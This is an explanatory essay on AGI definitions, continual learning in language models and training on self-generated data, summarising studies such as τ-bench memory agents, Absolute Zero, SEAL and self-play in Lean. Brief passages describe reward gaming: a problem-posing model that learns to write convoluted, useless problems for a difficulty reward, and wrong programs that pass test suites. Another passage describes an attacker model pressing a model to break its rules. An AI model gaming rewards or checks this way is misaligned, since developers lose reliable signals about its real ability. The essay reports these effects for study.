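In November 2026 an Anthropic mathematician announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a problem about prime numbers that dates from 1859. Elon Musk responded that superintelligence had arrived. According to NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026), LeCun replied that no car can yet drive itself everywhere a person can, although most 17-year-olds learn to drive in about 20 hours. He added that no robot comes close to what an eight-year-old can do without prior training.

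One reader objected that a 17-year-old has had 17 years of training. People do bring years of seeing and moving to their first driving lesson, but 17 years is about 150,000 hours, far less than the billions of hours of driving data in LeCun's comparison. Another reader pointed out that driverless cars already carry paying passengers, but those cars don't meet LeCun's standard of driving everywhere.

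Whether any of this counts against AGI depends on the definition. A system that cannot drive could meet the definition given by Hendrycks and colleagues or the one given by Morris and colleagues, but not the standard that Hassabis set in January.

### Uneven ability in people

People's abilities are uneven too, so a definition of general intelligence that excludes an AI system for any weakness would also exclude every person. Most lawyers can't repair a car, for example. Some ARC-AGI-3 games were too hard for most of the people who tried them, and METR's set includes tasks that no human tester completed.

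This is a good reply to anyone who treats a single failure as proof that a system isn't general, but it doesn't show that AI systems are uneven in the same way as people. Because of the general factor in human test scores, an employer can infer a good deal about a job candidate from a few tests. The same kind of inference could fail for a model. Someone who knew only that a model had helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis might reasonably but wrongly expect it to notice that a website was dull.

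A lawyer who needs to repair cars can take a course and remember what it taught, whereas a model with fixed weights depends on other software to store what it learns.

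## Can language models keep learning after training?

Continual learning means learning new things over time without forgetting old ones. Suppose a bank uses a language model to answer customers, then changes its rules for replacing lost cards. An employee who hears about the change will still know about it days later, but the model was trained before the change, and talking to customers doesn't alter its weights. The bank has four ways to get something like continual learning from a model already in use.

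### Four ways to adapt

The bank can give the model the new rule without changing its weights, either by including the rule in the model's input, which is in-context learning, or by saving it in an external memory store that the model searches. The bank can also change the weights. It can train the model on examples of the rule, or it can use reinforcement learning from use, which means scoring the model's handling of real lost-card requests and training it to repeat what scored well.

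| | What it stores | How long it lasts | Main cost | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-context learning | Text in the current input | Until the conversation ends or the text no longer fits | Processing a longer input for every answer | There is too much text, or earlier examples mislead the model |
| External memory | Notes or documents outside the model | Until someone changes or deletes them | Writing notes, searching them and reading the results | The search misses the right note or finds an outdated one |
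| Weight updates from examples | Changes to the weights | Until later training overwrites them | Preparing examples, training, and testing the model again | The model forgets other things, or answers confidently about things it never learned |
| Reinforcement learning from use | Changes to the weights that favour high-scoring behaviour | Until later training overwrites them | Collecting and scoring attempts, training, and testing again | The model forgets, or unreliable scores teach it the wrong thing |

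A language model's input can hold only a limited number of tokens (words or pieces of words). Epoch AI's *The huge potential implications of long context inference* estimates that 1 million tokens hold at most half an hour of computer work recorded as screenshots. Eight months of work recorded this way would take about 10 billion tokens. Text and sound take far fewer, so 40 million tokens might hold several months of work recorded as text and sound.

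A longer input can also make answers worse. *Understanding Generalization and Forgetting in In-Context Continual Learning* (Li, Ding and Hu, 2026) analyses a simplified, one-layer version of attention, the mechanism by which language models combine information from different parts of their input. When this system is given examples of multiplying by 2, then equally many of multiplying by 6, and is asked to continue the second task, it multiplies by roughly 4, the average. Adding more examples of both tasks in equal numbers doesn't help, because the average stays the same. Real models have many layers and can often tell which examples are relevant, so they don't necessarily fail this badly.

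An external store avoids some of this because the model reads only the notes that a search returns. But *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026) warns that a growing store gets worse unless something removes old material, because outdated and low-quality entries start to crowd out the useful ones. People can read a bad note and delete it, whereas *Always-On Agents* (2026) points out that a change to the weights leaves no record of which fact it overwrote or how to restore it.

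Training lets the model answer without reading notes. Developers often leave the original weights unchanged and train a small set of additional ones, known as a LoRA adapter, which is cheaper. They still have to test the model after every update. Gabe Goodhart, an AI architect at IBM, says in IBM's *AI inches toward a more human kind of memory* that people trust models with fixed weights because what worked yesterday should work today.

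### Catastrophic forgetting

Training can destroy old knowledge because the same weights are involved in many different answers. Suppose a tiny network has two weights, *a* and *b*. It answers a question with inputs *p* and *q* by calculating

*a* × *p* + *b* × *q*.

The first question has inputs 1 and 1, and the right answer is 2. Both weights, *a* and *b*, are 1, so the network gets it right. The second question has inputs 1 and 0, and the right answer is 3. Training on the second question changes only *a*, because *b* is multiplied by 0 and doesn't affect the answer. When *a* reaches 3, the network answers the second question correctly, but its answer to the first has changed from 2 to 4.

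The psychologists Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen described this problem in small neural networks in 1989. It is called catastrophic forgetting because the loss can be sudden and severe, and it still affects large language models. People usually forget more gradually. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains that the hippocampus, a structure deep in the brain, quickly stores new memories in largely separate groups of neurons, while the neocortex changes slowly.

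IBM's article lists three kinds of remedy, and each has a counterpart in the tiny network:

- **Replay** means training on old material along with the new. Weights of 3 and −1 answer both questions correctly, but the network will find them only if it trains on both.
- **Regularisation** limits changes to weights that matter for old tasks. Holding *a* at 1 protects the first answer but makes the second impossible to learn.
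- **Added capacity** gives the new task weights of its own. A third weight that only the second question uses could supply the missing 2, but the network then grows with each addition.

Regularisation shows most clearly the trade-off between stability, the ability to keep old knowledge, and plasticity, the ability to learn new things. More of one often means less of the other.

Replay, which means rehearsing old material while learning new material, can greatly reduce forgetting. In *In-Cell Learning* (2026), a model kept 19.3% of its first task after five later updates without replay, and 84.8% with it. Even with replay, a model that learned 3,000 facts in sequence recalled only 31.0% of them, compared with 61.2% for one trained on all of them at once.

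### A bank agent that takes notes

*Learning on the Job* (Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem, July 2026) tested whether a model with fixed weights could improve by keeping notes. It used 97 banking tasks from the τ-bench benchmark. In each task, a second model plays a customer, and the model being tested has to find the bank's rules among about 700 documents and make the right changes in a database. An attempt succeeds if the database ends up in the correct state.

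The agent, Mistral Large, tried each of the 97 tasks four times, attempting all of them once before repeating any. In the first of three conditions, it could search the bank's documents but kept no memory between trials. In the "experience" condition, it learned after each conversation whether it had succeeded, and wrote a rule about what to do or avoid in such a situation. In the "instruction" condition, it also received the correct sequence of actions after a failure, too late to help with that conversation.

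The main measure, pass^1, is the share of the 388 conversations that succeeded. The hold rate is how often a task solved in one trial was solved again in the next.

| Mistral Large | pass^1 | Tasks solved at least once | Hold rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 0.064 | 13 of 97 | Not reported |
| Experience | 0.103 | 16 of 97 | 0.88 |
| Instruction | 0.170 | 32 of 97 | 0.65 |
| Notes written by Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.289 | 51 of 97 | Not reported |

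Corrections helped the agent solve more tasks, but less consistently. The hold rates correspond to about 23 successes out of 26 with experience and 28 out of 43 with instruction, so the difference is uncertain. The difference may also reflect task difficulty, since the corrections led to successes on 22 tasks that the agent never solved without memory. The hold rate also doesn't measure memory alone, since Claude Sonnet 5 had a 70% chance of repeating a success without any notes, compared with 83% when it learned from corrections.

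Because each task came up four times, the agent might have just been storing answers. Tablan and colleagues reply that the notes contain general rules, that the customer behaves differently each time, and that another model can use the notes. But their results suggest that the learning was narrow. Late in the first round, the store already held lessons from most of the other tasks, yet the agents with memory solved only 5 and 9 tasks in that round, compared with 6 without memory. Tablan and colleagues think this is because each task depends on its own rule. The experiment therefore shows that an agent can get better at handling situations it has met before, but not that it gets better at banking in general.

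Mistral Large scored 0.289 when it read a finished set of notes that Sonnet had built from corrections. This was higher than both the 0.170 Mistral scored with its own notes and the 0.248 Sonnet scored without notes. The result suggests that Mistral could use better notes than it managed to accumulate. But the comparison is uneven, because Mistral started with no notes of its own. In its fourth trial with its own notes, it solved 23 of 97 tasks, or 0.237, which is much closer to 0.289. With Sonnet's notes, Mistral had a success rate of only 31% on the 49 tasks that Sonnet had solved and Mistral never had, so having a useful note often wasn't enough.

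Sonnet also improved, from 0.248 to 0.314, with notes written by Mistral, a much weaker model at these tasks. All three researchers work for The Memory Company, which makes the memory system, and they ran each condition once. The feedback in their experiments was always correct, which a real bank couldn't guarantee.

### Twenty facts in the weights

Also in July, in *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) tried to teach a model 20 invented facts by changing its weights. One fact was that a metal called Zorvathine melts when it cools below −10 °C. They used Qwen3-4B, which has about 4 billion weights, far fewer than leading models. They trained it on one fact at a time, starting each update from the weights left by the previous one.

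A model can repeat a sentence without being able to use it, so the tests included questions such as whether a Zorvathine container would stay solid with liquid nitrogen inside. Under strict grading, an answer that only repeated the melting rule didn't count as correct.

O'Neill and colleagues compared two kinds of training data and two broad ways of training. The repeated statements gave the same fact in two fixed forms, while the varied examples consisted of 24 different items, including rewordings, questions with answers, and consequences of the fact. They also tried distillation, in which a "teacher" copy of the model has the fact in its input, and a "student" copy without the fact learns to produce the same word probabilities. On-policy distillation uses answers that the student began, and off-policy distillation uses answers that the teacher wrote.

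After all 20 updates, the model answered this share of questions about the first 19 facts correctly:

| Training method | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Repeated statements | 1% |
| Off-policy distillation | 13% |
| On-policy distillation, two versions | 27% and 31% |
| Varied examples | 46% |

O'Neill and colleagues tested whether varied examples work by storing each fact more firmly. They taught the model one fact and then ten more, and varied the training data separately for the first fact and the later ones. The model answered 8–9% of questions about the first fact correctly when the later facts came as repeated statements, and 44–48% when they came as varied examples. How it had learned the first fact made no clear difference. Whether the model remembers a fact therefore depends mostly on how developers teach it later facts.

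After training on repeated statements, the model got every question about some facts it had learned wrong, but it still gave the original sentences a higher probability than it had before learning them. A median of 69% of the original increase in probability remained. About two thirds of its wrong answers included content from a fact it had learned later. O'Neill and colleagues suggest that the model may have kept the knowledge but lost access to it, though they haven't shown that the old facts can be recovered.

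The updates also damaged other abilities. Even with varied examples, the model's average score on a small set of mathematics, general-knowledge and formatting questions fell from 81.0% to 62.3%. The varied examples changed the weights less overall than the repeated statements did, which may explain part of their advantage.

### Four kinds of change

A bank's new rule is one kind of change. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026), another study from July, compared eight methods on four kinds. Two methods rewrote the model's instructions, two trained it on examples (one by distillation), two used reinforcement learning, and two compressed material for the model to use later. Most of the tests used Qwen3-8B.

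For a sequence of tasks, the researchers measured every task after every stage of training. If *R*(*i*, *j*) is the score on task *j* after stage *i*, and *K* is the final stage, the change in an earlier task is

*R*(*K*, *j*) − *R*(*j*, *j*).

If a model scores 70% on a task just after training on it and 55% at the end of training, the change of −15 points indicates forgetting. The researchers also checked whether training on earlier tasks improved the model's score on a later task before it trained on that task.

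The first test covered software tool use, then financial questions, then biology. GEPA, a method that keeps revising the model's instructions, raised the score on financial questions by almost 40 points, but nearly all of that gain disappeared after the biology stage. Only self-distillation finished at or above its starting level on all three tasks. The model learned little with the compression methods.

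The second test used facts that had changed on Wikipedia, plus a set of unchanged facts to check whether the updates did damage. In the first version of the test, self-distillation's score on the unchanged facts fell from about 0.30 to 0.15, but many of the "changes" were only reformatting. When the researchers removed these and gave credit for partly correct answers, the damage disappeared, and most methods neither learned the new facts nor harmed the old ones. The two reinforcement-learning methods scored about 0.22 on the last set of changed facts, compared with 0.17 for the untrained model. This modest gain from a single run is too little to support the paper's broad claim that reinforcement learning adapts best to changed facts.

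Reinforcement learning did worse in the third test, which was to predict from a company's annual report whether its share price would rise or fall over the next 30 days. Luck often decides the result, so training may reward a bad analysis over a good one. Self-distillation was right about 62% of the time on future years. Each year had only 50 test reports, so random guessing would do that well on a single year about 6% of the time.

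The fourth test used web application tasks in which each step depended on the one before, such as creating a label, renaming it and applying it to an email. Both notes and training helped. A file of advice from earlier attempts raised Qwen-32B's success rate on three-step tasks from 32.4% to 46.5%. The smaller Qwen-8B completed none of these tasks until it trained on a stronger model's successful attempts, after which it completed 40.0%. It completed only 6.7% of ten-step tasks.

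Some of the failures may be due to too little training, since the methods that updated the weights had only 500 examples and about 16 updates per stage.

### Learning from rewards

In *CLaaS*, Fallah, Naihin and colleagues (2026) studied reinforcement learning from use more directly. Their model had to follow complicated rules while an attacker model tried to talk it into breaking them. The attacker adapted as the model improved. After each conversation, a verifier checked whether the model had followed the rules, and the system used the result to update a LoRA adapter while the model remained in use. The system kept recent conversations so that it could train on them more than once.

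After 100 scenarios, the best version followed the rules 75.2% of the time, compared with 27.2% for the unadapted model. A model with examples from earlier conversations in its input reached 24.1%, so in-context learning didn't help. The trained model also forgot about half as much, losing 4.2 points on earlier scenarios instead of 8.9. But all the scenarios were of one kind, and the test didn't measure whether unrelated abilities, such as arithmetic, got worse.

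The choice of algorithm also mattered. Two other reinforcement-learning methods reached 49.0% and 43.9%. Training with one of them became unstable when the system reused conversations for too long, because the older version of the model that produced them behaved differently from the current one.

### Are good notes enough?

In 2025 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel described the lack of continual learning as a "huge huge problem" that developers wouldn't solve within a few years. Transformer reports that Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, agreed with him. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, thought the problem might be easier than it looked, and his colleague Sholto Douglas predicted a satisfying solution in 2026. The published experiments don't show such a solution, though laboratories may have methods they haven't published.

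People also disagree about what a solution would be. Some think long inputs and well-kept notes will be enough. *Or: When Memories Get Good*, a post on the forum LessWrong, observes that newer models are better at ignoring irrelevant notes and finding details in long texts. It expects these trends to make this kind of learning quite useful in 2026 and 2027 without any theoretical breakthrough. O'Neill and colleagues' results offer some support for this view. After 20 updates with varied examples, their model got about 46% of the harder questions right from its weights alone and 77% with the relevant fact in its input.

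The opposing view is that real competence requires changing a model's weights. A violin student who takes excellent notes but never practises won't play well. *PEAM* (2026) makes a similar point about Minecraft agents, whose library of recorded skills can grow while the underlying model stays the same. *Learning, Fast and Slow* proposes combining weight updates with in-context learning, which is quick and takes little compute but usually can't match the gains from updating weights. *Are we in a continual learning overhang* argues that AGI could arrive sooner than people expect if methods for updating weights scale up.

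*Route to Remember* (Fang, Yin and colleagues, November 2026) compared the two approaches directly. Models had to remember facts about simulated users over more than 100 conversation sessions per user. A model that had learned the facts through distillation answered 59.9% of 1,438 questions correctly without notes. Models scored 47.8% when they searched stored notes and 51.9% when the extracted notes were put directly into their input. But the knowledge in the weights faded, and searching did better on questions asked again about 20 sessions later. The model that had learned the facts through distillation was also worse at recognising when it had never been told something.

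Combining the methods worked best, with 66.1% of answers correct. The model first answered from its weights, and a checker compared the answer with the notes. If the notes didn't support the answer, the original model used them to answer again.

In Fang and colleagues' study, ordinary training on examples scored 36.9%, far below distillation, whereas O'Neill and colleagues found that ordinary training did better. The choice of teacher may explain part of the difference. Fang and colleagues used the original model as the teacher, and found that errors built up when the teacher was instead a copy that had already been through earlier updates. O'Neill and colleagues used such a copy in their main comparison. The two studies also used different questions and training data, so neither establishes which method is better in general.

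The experiments show that a model with fixed weights can improve at recurring tasks by using notes, and that a model can learn things from changes to its weights that it doesn't learn from examples in its input. They also show that how much a network forgets depends on its training data and not only on the network itself, since changing only the data raised retention from 1% to 46%.

These experiments don't settle how the largest models would fare. Most of the weight-updating experiments used models with 4 to 9 billion weights, although Fang and colleagues found that distillation also beat notes at 27 billion. Larger models won't necessarily forget less. Fallah and colleagues cite earlier work in which forgetting got worse as models grew. Most of the sequences were also short, at 3 to 20 updates, whereas an employee may learn something new every day for years. *Representation Drift in Continual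 Learning* (2026) points out that even slight damage from each update will eventually wear down a model's general abilities if it accumulates.

How much the dispute matters depends on the definition of general intelligence. Hendrycks and colleagues switch off external tools when they test long-term memory, so an agent that relies on a notebook would score zero on that test. A bank using the same agent, however, would care only whether it replaced a customer's card correctly.

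*Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) proposes a division of labour like the one between the hippocampus and the neocortex. An agent would record an experience as a note, test the note in use, and train it into the weights only once it had proved reliable. The note must still be turned into training examples, which the model in Fang and colleagues' experiment did itself by writing questions and answers about each fact.

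## Can a system overcome a shortage of data by making its own?

People may not write enough new text to keep up with the growth of AI. Developers therefore want models to produce data that nobody has supplied, as well as turn existing facts into training examples.

### When text could run out

*Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) reports that the amount of text on the web grows roughly linearly, while the compute used to train AI models grows exponentially. The main projection of when training sets will catch up with the supply comes from *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022, revised 2024).

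Epoch AI, the institute behind the paper, originally expected developers to use up high-quality text by 2024. In its revision, it estimates the supply at about 300 trillion tokens and gives an 80% chance that training sets will reach that size between 2026 and 2032. It moved the date later because of evidence that carefully filtered web pages can be better for training than books and scientific papers, and that models can train on the same text several times without much harm.

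The 2028 projection applies to developers who divide their compute between larger models and more text in the most efficient way. Many developers instead train smaller models on extra text, because small models are cheaper to run. Doing this moderately moves the projected date up to 2027, and doing it to an extreme moves it up to 2025.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a much lower figure for high-quality text on the public internet, about 10 trillion tokens, and reports that training sets are already approaching it. Epoch AI's 2022 estimate was about the same, but Epoch later counted more web pages as high-quality and allowed for repetition. The date therefore depends heavily on which text counts as usable.

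Running out of new text wouldn't stop progress immediately. Epoch AI estimates that enlarging models without adding text could improve them as much as a hundredfold increase in compute would, before the gains levelled off. Developers could also use video, which is far more plentiful than text, although a frame usually carries less meaning than a paragraph.

Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) argues that limited data already reduces the gains from larger pre-training runs, but that new techniques such as reinforcement learning kept up the overall pace of progress in 2025. The essay distinguishes three kinds of shortage. A developer may need more data of the same kind, better examples of skills the data already covers, or examples of skills it doesn't cover at all. For example, billions of lines of code include few demonstrations of how a good researcher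 chooses a project.

Developers can get more training data from existing text by having a model add explanations to it. *Thinking Augmented Pre-training* (2025) tested this with two models of 8 billion weights. Both had the same 10 billion tokens of original text and trained on 40 billion tokens in total. The first model trained on the original text four times, while the second went through it once with generated reasoning added. The first model's scores levelled off or improved slowly, while the second's kept rising, especially in mathematics. Generating the reasoning took additional compute beyond that used for training.

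### The generate-and-check loop

A model can also produce training data that isn't based on a particular text. The usual method is a loop:

1. The model makes several attempts at each problem in a set.
2. A verifier checks the attempts.
3. The developer's software keeps those that pass.
4. The model trains on them, which makes similar answers more likely.
5. The improved model tries again, often on harder problems.

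Reinforcement learning with a verifier is a version of this loop that can also make low-scoring answers less likely.

The method is only as good as the answers it keeps. Suppose the model solves a problem in a fraction *p* of its attempts, and the verifier accepts every right answer but also a fraction *f* of the wrong ones. The share of kept answers that are right is

*p* / (*p* + *f* × (1 − *p*)).

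The table shows what happens to 1,000 attempts:

| Success rate (*p*) | Wrong answers accepted (*f*) | Right answers kept | Wrong answers kept | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5% | 500 | 25 | 95% |
| 10% | 5% | 100 | 45 | 69% |
| 1% | 5% | 10 | about 50 | 17% |
| 1% | 0.1% | 10 | about 1 | 91% |

A verifier that works well on easy problems accepts mostly wrong answers on hard ones, because models produce many more wrong answers there. A model that moves on to harder problems therefore needs a better verifier.

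The results of later rounds depend on why the verifier makes mistakes. Suppose training makes the model's new attempts match the mix of answers it kept, so that its success rate rises from 10% to 69%. If the verifier's errors are random, it catches 95% of the remaining wrong answers in the next round, and 98% of the kept answers are right. Even the model that started at 1% would reach 80% in its second round. But some wrong answers may pass every time, such as a program that gives the right output for every case in a test suite but fails on all others. If all the verifier's errors are of this kind, the first model stays at 69% and the second at 17%, however often they repeat the loop.

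Even with a perfect verifier, a model learns little from problems it always solves and nothing from problems it never solves. If each attempt has a 10% chance of success, a model that makes eight attempts at a problem has a 57% chance of getting at least one right answer to train on. If each attempt has a 1% chance, that falls to 8%.

### Playing against itself

Board games meet both requirements. AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017, learned Go by playing against itself, without studying human games. The rules determine who has won, so the verifier makes no mistakes. The opponent is always about as strong as the program, so the difficulty stays suitable as the program improves.

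STaR, a method that Eric Zelikman and colleagues published in 2022, taught language models to reason using data they generated themselves. A model wrote out its reasoning on questions with known answers, then trained on the reasoning that led to correct answers. The method checks only the answer, so on a multiple-choice question with five options, bad reasoning that ends in a random guess has a one-in-five chance of passing.

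STaR still needed people to supply questions and answers. In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) had one model both invent the problems and solve them. As proposer, the model writes a short Python program and an input for it. The computer runs the program to get the output. As solver, the model then sees part of the program, input and output, and has to work out the rest.

For example, a program might reverse a list, then drop the first item. Given the input 1, 2, 3, it returns 2, 1. The solver may have to predict this output from the program and the input, or find an input that produces it. If the task is to find an input, 1, 2, 9 is also correct, and running the program confirms that. In a third kind of problem, the solver has to write the program from examples of inputs and outputs. Software discards proposals that crash, use risky functions or give different results when it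 runs them twice.

The solver earns a reward for each right answer. If *s* is the share of attempts that succeed, the proposer's reward for a problem is

1 − *s*, or 0 if *s* is 0 or 1.

The proposer therefore gains nothing from problems that are trivial or impossible. If the solver makes eight attempts, a problem it gets right four times earns the proposer 0.5, and one it gets right only once earns 0.875.

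Zhao and colleagues started with Qwen2.5-7B-Coder, a model with about 7 billion weights. Its average over programming and mathematics benchmarks rose from 40.2 to 50.4. The best comparable model, trained on 57,000 mathematics problems selected by people, scored 48.6. Most of the gain was in mathematics, where the average rose from 23.9 to 39.1, although the model had practised only on programs. The gain increased with model size, from 5.7 points with 3 billion weights to 10.2 with 7 billion and 13.2 with 14 billion.

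The "zero" in the name means that people selected none of the problems or answers. The model had already been pre-trained on vast amounts of human writing and code, so the experiment doesn't show that a model could learn to reason without such data. Larger models gained more, which suggests that the method works best when the starting model already knows a lot.

### Useful problems and merely hard ones

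Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, found that in long runs, a model rewarded for posing difficult problems learns to pose complicated ones that teach the solver nothing useful. They aimed to solve as many as possible of 3,323 mathematics problems with proofs in Lean, a programming language whose compiler can check proofs automatically.

The system has three copies of one 7-billion-weight model. The Conjecturer takes an unsolved problem and writes a related, easier one. The Solver attempts each original and invented problem eight times. The Guide scores each invented problem for relevance and clarity. The Conjecturer's reward is the Guide's score multiplied by a reward for difficulty, so a hard but irrelevant problem earns little.

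For a problem about a triangle, the Conjecturer wrote an easier version that assumed an order for the lengths of the sides, which is a useful step towards the full proof. Without the Guide, it eventually wrote a convoluted statement for the same problem, with several claims joined by "or". More than 80% of its problems eventually had this form, compared with less than 10% of the originals. The Solver got more problems to train on but solved fewer of the originals. Bailey and colleagues estimate that the system would eventually solve 67.1% of the originals with the Guide and 65.5% without it, a difference only slightly larger than the 1.1 points below which they recommend caution. Showing the Conjecturer the unsolved problems mattered more. When they removed both this and the Guide, the system did no better than ordinary reinforcement learning.

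After about 200 rounds, the small model had solved more problems than a related model with 671 billion weights. However, the small model had about 1,600 attempts at each problem and trained on its successes, while the large model had four attempts. The system also solved almost 10% of the 1,346 problems that ordinary reinforcement learning never solved. It made twice as many attempts as ordinary reinforcement learning did, but it had been making steady progress on those problems from the beginning.

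People contributed more to this result than the three roles suggest. Bailey and colleagues read bad problems from a long trial run, then wrote the Guide's instructions to score such problems lower. The Guide doesn't learn, but they expect it would need to learn for the hardest problems, because the most useful stepping stones change as the Solver improves.

Other work from 2026 also found that self-play is hard to sustain. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey, treats stability as the central issue. *When Updating Stops Being Learning* (2026) cites evidence that the filter that selects training problems matters more for stability than the reward design. *Explorer-Zero* (2026) addresses long tasks, where a solver may do most of the work correctly and still fail. As the proposer explores a task, it produces checkpoints that software can verify, so the solver can earn a reward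 for finishing part of the task.

### Writing lessons from a text

A model can also learn how to turn a text into good training examples. In *Self-Adapting Language Models*, Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025) built a system called SEAL that does this. SEAL gives a model a passage, and the model writes a list of statements that follow from it. A copy of the model trains on the statements and then answers questions about the passage without seeing it. The original model then trains to write more lists like the ones that led to the best results.

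They tested SEAL on Qwen2.5-7B. The middle column shows the share of right answers after learning one passage at a time, and the last column shows the share after learning 200 passages together:

| Training material | One passage | 200 passages |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7% | 32.7% |
| The passage alone | 33.5% | 32.2% |
| Passage and statements by the untrained writer | 39.7% | 41.0% |
| Passage and statements by GPT-4.1 | 46.3% | 39.4% |
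| SEAL | 47.0% | 43.8% |

Training a small model on a passage alone barely helped, but statements about the passage helped a lot. With practice, the model wrote training examples for itself that were at least as good as those from GPT-4.1, a much larger model.

Zweiger and colleagues also had a model with 1 billion weights choose how to vary the examples in ARC puzzles and how to train on them. With practice, its choices led to a right answer in 29 of 40 attempts (72.5%), up from 8 (20%). The test used only eight puzzles, with five attempts at each. The researchers had selected puzzles that the model could solve with the best settings designed by people, which scored 100%.

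SEAL needs people to supply both the passages and the questions that measure success. The model could write its own questions, but then it might test only what it already understood. SEAL is also slow, because a copy of the model has to train on each set of statements before the system can score it. This takes 30 to 45 seconds per set, so a round with 50 passages and five sets for each would take two to three hours if the system scored them one after another. The model also tends to forget earlier passages as it learns new ones, a problem called catastrophic forgetting.

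The model is also limited in how it can change itself. *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026) points out that SEAL lets it choose only training data and settings for a fixed training procedure, though a system could in principle write any program for changing itself.

### Can a model learn from its own output?

A common objection is that a model's output can't contain anything that wasn't already in the model. Information theory has a precise version of this. If a model has no information about the population of a town, it can't gain any by processing its own text, however much it writes.

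The objection is correct about a model that trains on everything it writes, but the loops described here add information from outside the model in the form of a verifier's verdicts. The more surprising a verdict is, the more information it carries. Information is measured in bits, and the result of a fair coin toss carries one bit. If a model succeeds half the time, a verdict from a perfect verifier also carries one bit on average. At a success rate of 10% it carries 0.47 bits, and at 1% only 0.08. This is another reason models learn the most from problems of medium difficulty.

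Computation can also make knowledge usable without adding facts about the world. The number 8,633 determines its two prime factors, but most people would have to work to find that they are 89 and 97. Checking the answer takes one multiplication. Once a model has found the factors, training can spare it from searching for them again. The rules of Go similarly determine which moves are best, but AlphaGo Zero had to play many games to find good ones.

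However, a model can calculate the melting point of a new alloy only if it has already learned enough physics to do so. Otherwise, somebody has to melt the alloy and measure it. SEAL takes its facts from the passages, and Absolute Zero gets the results of programs by running them.

Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain*, reached a similar conclusion from experiments with a programming task. They found that self-play levels off when the model produces more data but the data contains no more that the next version can learn. They recommend adding outside material and new sources of problems and, as the problems get richer, increasing the model's size and the compute it uses to answer them.

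Some methods use the model as its own verifier, for example by treating its most common answer as correct. If a model gives the right answer in 40% of its attempts and its wrong answers are all different, training on the most common answer will help. But if it makes the same mistake in 50% of its attempts, training will reinforce that mistake. Zweiger and colleagues argue that such methods are limited by the model's own judgement, and they consider learning from external data more powerful.

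### Model collapse

If nobody checks a model's output, repeatedly training new models on it can make them worse. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues described this in 2024 as model collapse. Suppose a word appears in one of every 1,000 sentences, and a model writes 1,000 sentences for its successor to learn from. The word has a 37% chance of appearing in none of them. If that happens, the successor never learns the word, and neither does any model trained only on the successor's output. Rare words and unusual facts are the most likely to disappear.

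Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues replied, also in 2024, that collapse happens when synthetic data replaces the original data, and that keeping the original data prevents it. A calculation shows why. Suppose a model estimates the average height in a town from a sample of people. It then generates an artificial sample of the same size around that average, and the next model estimates the average from that sample. Each generation adds a new random error of the same typical size. After 100 generations, the typical error is 10 times the original.

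If each model instead uses the real sample and all the invented ones, the hundredth sample makes up only a hundredth of the data, so its error has little effect. The typical error after *n* generations is the original one multiplied by

√(1 + 1/2² + 1/3² + … + 1/*n*²).

This never exceeds about 1.28 or falls below 1, however many generations there are. Keeping the original data stops the estimate from getting much worse, but improving it would require measuring more people.

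Developers rarely need to throw away human writing, so the most severe collapse seems avoidable. Forethought reports that purely synthetic data often does worse than a mixture with some human data, which fits Gerstgrasser and colleagues' argument. A milder loss can occur even with filtering. *When Updating Stops Being Learning* describes an experiment in which a model trained on its own output gave more right answers on its first attempt, but its answers became less varied and it did worse on unfamiliar kinds of problems.

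### New abilities or more reliable ones?

Even when the loop works, it may only make a model more consistent at things it could already do. In 2025 Yue and colleagues argued that this is the main effect of reinforcement learning with a verifier. They compared models before and after such training, with many attempts at each problem. The trained models did better on the first attempt, but the original models caught up given enough attempts.

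One would expect this if the untrained model already had the ability but used it unreliably. A model that solves a problem in 5% of its attempts will almost certainly solve it at least once in 100 attempts. Training might raise its success rate to 60% without enabling it to solve anything new. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) also gives a theoretical reason for this view. If a model never produces a right answer, it never receives a reward, so training has nothing to strengthen.

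*What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) describes more evidence for this view. Models can already check their work and go back to an earlier step before reinforcement learning, and one study found that the training mainly teaches them when to do so. In another study, starting the answer of a model without this training with a short cue such as "Alright" produced much of the improvement that the training brings.

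*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* argues the opposite, that models gain new abilities by getting better at the steps that make up longer solutions. Suppose a problem takes 20 steps, and a model has an independent 50% chance of getting each one right. It will solve the whole problem about once in a million attempts. If it practises on shorter problems until it gets each step right 95% of the time, it will solve the long problem in about 36% of its attempts.

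Bailey and colleagues' results also support this view. Their system practised on easier problems that it had invented, and it then solved problems that ordinary reinforcement learning didn't. It also did better than taking more samples from the original model. Yue and colleagues may therefore be right about training on a fixed set of problems, while a system that finds useful intermediate problems can go further. For the shortage of data, what matters in practice is whether the model can now solve problems for which nobody has written a solution, whatever one calls the improvement.

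### When checking is slow or unreliable

Bailey and colleagues' system needed 6.3 million attempts to overtake the larger model, which was practical only because a computer can check a proof quickly. If each attempt were instead a two-week experiment on living cells, a laboratory that could run 1,000 at a time would need more than 240 years.

Biological experiments are also noisy. Suppose 1% of a model's hypotheses are right, and an experiment confirms every right one but also 5% of the wrong ones. Out of every 1,000 hypotheses, the experiment confirms roughly 60, and only about 17% of those are right, as in the earlier table. If the laboratory repeats the experiment on those 60, about 80% of the ones confirmed again are right. But repetition helps only if the errors are random. If the cells are contaminated, the same wrong hypotheses may pass again.

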